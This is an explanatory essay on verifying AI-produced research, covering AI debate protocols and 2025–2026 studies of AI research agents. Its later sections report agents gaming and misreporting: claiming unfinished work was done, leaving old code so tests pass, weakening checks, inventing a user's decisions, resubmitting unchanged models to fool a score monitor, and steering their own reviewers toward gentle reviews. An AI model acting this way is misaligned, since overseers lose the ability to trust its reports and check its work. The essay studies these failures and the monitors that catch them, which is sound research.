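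Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in 2024. The judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while the debaters could read the stories and show the judges verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. The result is encouraging, but a quotation can often settle a question about a story, and scientific disputes may have no decisive passage to quote.

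### An error that neither side can find

The theorem about debate assumes that the honest debater can find the weak point in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, who had been studying debates between people, described a way this assumption can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate.

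Suppose, for example, that a 600-digit number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. One debater claims that the number is prime. He divides its possible factors, up to its square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest debater can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number. If she has to challenge one range, she will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor, and the judge will think she has lost.

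In this case she could show the judge the quick test. But a chemist may know from experience that a 50-page argument for a new reaction must be wrong, without being able to say which page contains the error. The judge can't reject every argument that has too many steps to check, because a correct argument of 1,000 steps would look the same.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which an honest AI can win with moderate computing power, even against an opponent with far more. People judge individual steps, but the honest AI must be able to carry out the entire chain of reasoning itself. The method therefore doesn't help the chemist, who has no complete argument of her own.

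### The prover and the estimator

In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which gives the two AIs different jobs. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches something that a person can judge.

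In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can defeat the false argument without finding the error. It can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of being empty and still give almost no chance to the claim that all of them are empty. These numbers are consistent, because 1,000 claims that each have a 0.1% chance of being false contain one false claim on average. The prover can win only by finding a probability that is noticeably wrong, and he can't do that because he doesn't know where the factor is.

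The reasoning resembles outcome indistinguishability, the specification under which a medical board can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones. The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover, with its computing power, can't show they are wrong. They can differ from the true probabilities, which here are 100% for 999 ranges and 0% for the other.

The theorem shows that the estimator can stop the prover from establishing a false claim, using computing power comparable to the prover's. It also shows that an honest prover can establish a true claim that has a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims hardly change the probability of the conclusion.

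This condition excludes many good arguments. Suppose a correct proof needs all 1,000 of its steps. A dishonest estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right and the conclusion almost no chance. The honest prover knows that each figure should be 100%, but she can't win a dispute over 0.1 percentage points.

By contrast, suppose the conclusion needs at least 20 of 40 trials to show a benefit, and 35 do. If the estimator lowers the probability for each of those 35 trials by five percentage points, the expected number falls only to about 33, and the conclusion still holds. To overturn it, the estimator would have to give some trials a clearly wrong probability, which the prover could challenge.

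The method therefore seems better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than to long chains of deduction. It usefully complements proof checking, which has no difficulty with long chains. But 40 trials offer less protection if they all used the same faulty questionnaire. Bowkis and colleagues worried about this kind of correlation.

The theorem also assumes that people judge the final, simplest claims well enough, and that training produces debaters who play close to their best. A real training method might not achieve this, particularly if an AI deliberately performed badly. It is also unknown how many important scientific arguments are stable, or could be made stable by rewriting them with more independent evidence.

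### One claim, several checks

Suppose an AI analyses the records of 40 trials and reports that a tablet reduces migraines in adults by 30%. A proof checker can confirm the theorem behind its statistical method and that its program carries out that method. An interactive proof can confirm that the AI ran the program on the stated records and obtained 30%. If the AI also proposes a dose, a verifier can show that the amount of the drug in the blood will stay below a chosen limit, given an accepted model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug.

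One question for debate is whether the trials' patients resemble the people who will take the tablet. The argument would be stable if many separate comparisons, such as age, sex and other illnesses, supported the same conclusion, and unstable if it depended entirely on one uncertain assumption about how migraines vary between countries.

All these checks start from the records. If a clinic invented some of its headache diaries, the proofs would still pass, and the debaters could expose the fraud only if it had left traces in the data. Somebody would have to visit the clinic or run another trial to find out whether the patients really had fewer headaches.

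## How well checks work on today's AI research systems

AI research systems rarely formally prove their conclusions. People mostly judge their work by running tests, asking for reviews or reading the log of what the system did. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how these systems handle evidence, and how often such checks detect poor handling.

### Gathering evidence and ignoring it

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight areas of science. Some tasks, such as simulating a molecule, had a known procedure. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained. The researchers combined three language models with two scaffolds, which are software that runs a model in a loop and gives it the results of its actions.

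Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, also labelled the steps of each run, for example as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. It never updated a belief in 71% of them, and it revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it in 26%. It used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%.

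Some of these figures are less bad than they look. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of runs) on tasks with a known procedure, where an agent that follows the procedure correctly may have no belief to revise. But they still ignored it in 60% of runs on the tasks that required hypotheses. The labels would also miss any change of mind that an agent didn't write down.

The researchers tried to help the agents by giving them steps from earlier successful runs. On a machine-learning task, one or two steps were enough. On the hardest identification tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They were also unreliable on these tasks, with the chance of succeeding on every attempt falling below 5% after four to six attempts.

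*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests how agents use evidence by changing the data instead of relying on the agents' notes. Shuffling and renaming the cells and genes in a dataset should not affect a sound analysis. The agents' answers agreed 98% of the time after such changes, the same as when the researchers reran the task on unchanged data.

The researchers then removed the evidence that supported the correct answer. A careful analyst would say that the data no longer settled the question. The Claude agents noticed that the evidence was missing but didn't act on it, and they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. Even when the researchers reversed the evidence so that it supported a different answer, the agents often kept the original one. Most of the agents that kept it never mentioned a conflict between the data and well-known biology, which might have been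 a reasonable ground for distrusting the data.

The agents may have known the biology from their training. Either way, the benchmark's score doesn't show whether an answer came from the data. Removing or reversing evidence can show this, and developers could write that behavioural check into a specification. They would have to know which evidence supports the answer, which is easy for a prepared exercise but harder for a new discovery.

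### Models that can apply Bayes' rule

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain why the agents fail to revise their beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave language models problems with a known correct posterior, as in the earlier coin example. Models that answered without working through the problem violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, calculated the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. With software tools, they also found good approximations to posteriors that are too hard to calculate exactly.

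Current AI-scientist systems make little use of this ability. According to the same paper, they typically choose between hypotheses using experimental scores or rules of thumb, without keeping a probability for each one.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that planned their own work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then on to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. The researchers wrote a protocol that requires the agent to give each hypothesis a starting probability and link every later change to a particular piece of evidence. With it, agents completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to updated belief and left a record that an auditor could follow.

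*From Prompts to Posteriors* suggests that reasoning models may make such protocols unnecessary. An auditor would still want the record, but even a tidy record doesn't prove that the evidence caused the change in probability. The auditor could test that by reversing the evidence and checking whether the probability changes.

Updating on stated numbers is also easier than knowing how far to trust one's own work, and Michael and colleagues found that models tend to be overconfident. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that current models did poorly in their reliability tests at telling which tasks they had completed successfully, even though models now succeed more often.

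Better calibration alone wouldn't solve this, because a model that reports the same confidence in every analysis can be calibrated without helping a reviewer find the wrong ones. A model doing real science also has to judge how much weight to give each study. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* proposes extending its forecasting tests to measure how missing details or a conflict of interest affect a model's beliefs.

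### Work that only looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that when he worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several tasks at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. Opus 4.5 didn't make this clear in its report but admitted it when he asked directly. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task.

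This is one experienced user's account, not a measurement. Greenblatt says he gives models unusually difficult work and lets them run unsupervised for long periods, so most users would probably see fewer problems. He guesses that training rewarded the models for work that looked good to human or automated graders, and he doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his projects.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a later analysis by the research organisation Transluce using its Docent tool, counted such behaviour in 8,600 real programming sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The researchers defined overselling as giving a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the record supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed version of this definition.

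It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work without permission in 1.9%. In one session, an agent used a broken tool to ask the user sixteen questions and received an empty reply to each. The agent then wrote a document recording the decisions the user had supposedly made, and saved it for other agents to rely on.

The researchers spot-checked the severe cases and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against them. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't find cases Opus 5 missed, so the true rates may be higher.

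The figures of 2% and "well over half" could both be accurate, since the two accounts cover different models and use different definitions. Greenblatt also thinks the problem is worst on hard tasks that a program can't easily check. If he is right, an average over ordinary programming sessions is a poor guide to how often an AI scientist would oversell an uncertain result.

### Three kinds of research

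In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a clear measurement improved, and normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, can't rely on experiments or formal proofs, so people have to judge it mainly by thinking about it.

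Carlsmith believes that people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research. He drew the distinction to discuss alignment research, which includes all three kinds of work, but it also helps explain why recent studies of AI research systems reach such different conclusions.

### Raising a number

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents tasks where the goal was to raise a score. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion and hiding uncertainty. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the scores, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

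The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined three to five of these scores with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%

A method that closed 80% of one gap and none of the other would score zero, so an agent couldn't score well by neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

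For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. So a specification with only a single test seems much easier to satisfy without fixing the fault.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to suggest methods, and gave each up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human suggestion for each of the seven faults the people worked on. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't see their scores and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

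An automated monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Other agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The paper reports none of the 39 methods. However, the 2.4% covers only cheating that the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

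### A judge for simulations

Scientific computer simulations can fail without any warning. A program that calculates the stress in a reactor component might run normally and produce smooth, plausible results that are wrong by a factor of three. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, tests a way to use three AI agents to catch such errors.

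A planning agent turns the scientist's request into a specification with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the conditions at the region's edges, the starting conditions, the quantities to report and the largest acceptable error. A judging agent then checks, for example, that the units are consistent, that the problem has a single stable solution and that the chosen method will converge on it. If the specification passes, a third agent writes and runs the program. The judging agent then checks the results against physical laws such as the conservation of mass.

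Without the judge, 56 of 134 test cases, or 42%, ended in a silent failure. The checks before the program ran caught 48 of these, and the checks on the results caught another six. The remaining two, 1.5% of all test cases, both involved points at which a system can suddenly take one of several paths, as when a column under a growing load buckles to the left or the right.

Of the 134 cases, Yang used 12 to design the judge and wrote 50 to defeat the system. The other 72 came from 12 outside scientists and give the best evidence of how the system would perform in practice. On those, the judge raised the success rate from 53% to 89%. The system gave a wrong answer to only one of the eight failed tasks. Two others ran out of memory, and the judge rejected the remaining five, three of them correctly because the problems had no well-defined solution.

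Even if the 134 cases were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of 4%. Yang, the only author, works for the company developing the system and calls this a significant conflict of interest. To reduce its effect, an independent coordinator collected the 72 tasks before the system ran any of them.

The judge's limit on the error holds only if the specification describes the right problem, and an AI writes the specification. On 20 deliberately difficult requests, the planning agent wrote incorrect equations four times. Yang reports in one place that the judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75% of such mistakes. A program could solve the wrong equations very accurately, so a scientist would still need to read the specification.

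### Two rejected papers

A checklist cannot specify which experiment would answer a new question. To test how well AI agents handle this part of research, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model has seen. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

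The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented computers. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests, often on invented or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

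A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts without seeing how the agents had produced them, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the research. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

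The AI reviewer was right to reject both papers, but the study can't show that the reviewer is a good judge. A program that rejected every paper would have had the same record. To measure the reviewer's judgement, researchers would also have to give it good papers and see whether it accepted them.

The agents' reports were more honest than Greenblatt's experience would suggest. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the error each time. The papers failed because of poor scientific judgement, so a check only for fraud would have passed them.

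Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and each grader had already answered the question in another way. Some of the study's leaders are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. To see whether the weaknesses came from one model or scaffold, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and found many of the same ones.

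### When the reviewer has only an argument to read

Greenblatt's AI reviewers were easier to mislead than the one in this study. When an agent set up its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a gentle review. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had succeeded when it had cheated, occasionally even after Greenblatt had told them to look for that kind of cheating. The reviewers usually did better when he told them to distrust the write-up and named the kind of cheating to look for.

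Chen and colleagues used a stricter arrangement, in which each agent had to submit a short paper before training began, describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. This makes it harder for an agent to win approval with a persuasive description, but it works only when there is code to read.

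In conceptual research, there is often nothing to check except the argument. Greenblatt's impression is that current models barely try on such tasks, and he expects similar problems to persist wherever experts often disagree about what is right. None of the studies measures this. The argument from Bowkis and colleagues about errors that reviewers can't recognise is also strongest for conceptual research.

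Carlsmith suggests using AI first for experimental research, including research on better ways to evaluate AI, and then using what people learn to automate conceptual work. The plan includes studying how an AI's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Existing results give reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.8 did well when Chen and colleagues gave it a score to improve, but badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open question. The tasks differed in many other ways, but the results show that success on measurable tasks doesn't guarantee success on open questions.

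### Stronger models and formal specifications

Some of these results may already be out of date. One of the three models in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success in that study, and the scaffold for 1.5%, so a better model could change the results considerably. But the stronger models in the study were more successful without showing a clearly different pattern of reasoning. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that, within a year, the particular problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI.

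Chen and colleagues did one early test with a system more capable than its supervisor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data that brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated test of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was training, by the index the researchers used, so the result can't show whether people or weaker models could check a far more capable system. The test also covered only the ten faults the researchers had chosen, and two of the three authors have Anthropic affiliations.

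These studies also don't test a system trained to meet a formal specification of good inference. Yang's specifications describe simulations, not how the AI should reason about evidence. LawZero's Predictor would learn from different data with a different objective, so today's agents are weak evidence about how well it would work, and the 2026 paper on it reported no experiments. Researchers could still give a trained Predictor the tests that expose problems in those agents. If they reversed strong evidence for a claim and the Predictor's probability didn't change, it would not be giving the posterior that its specification requires.
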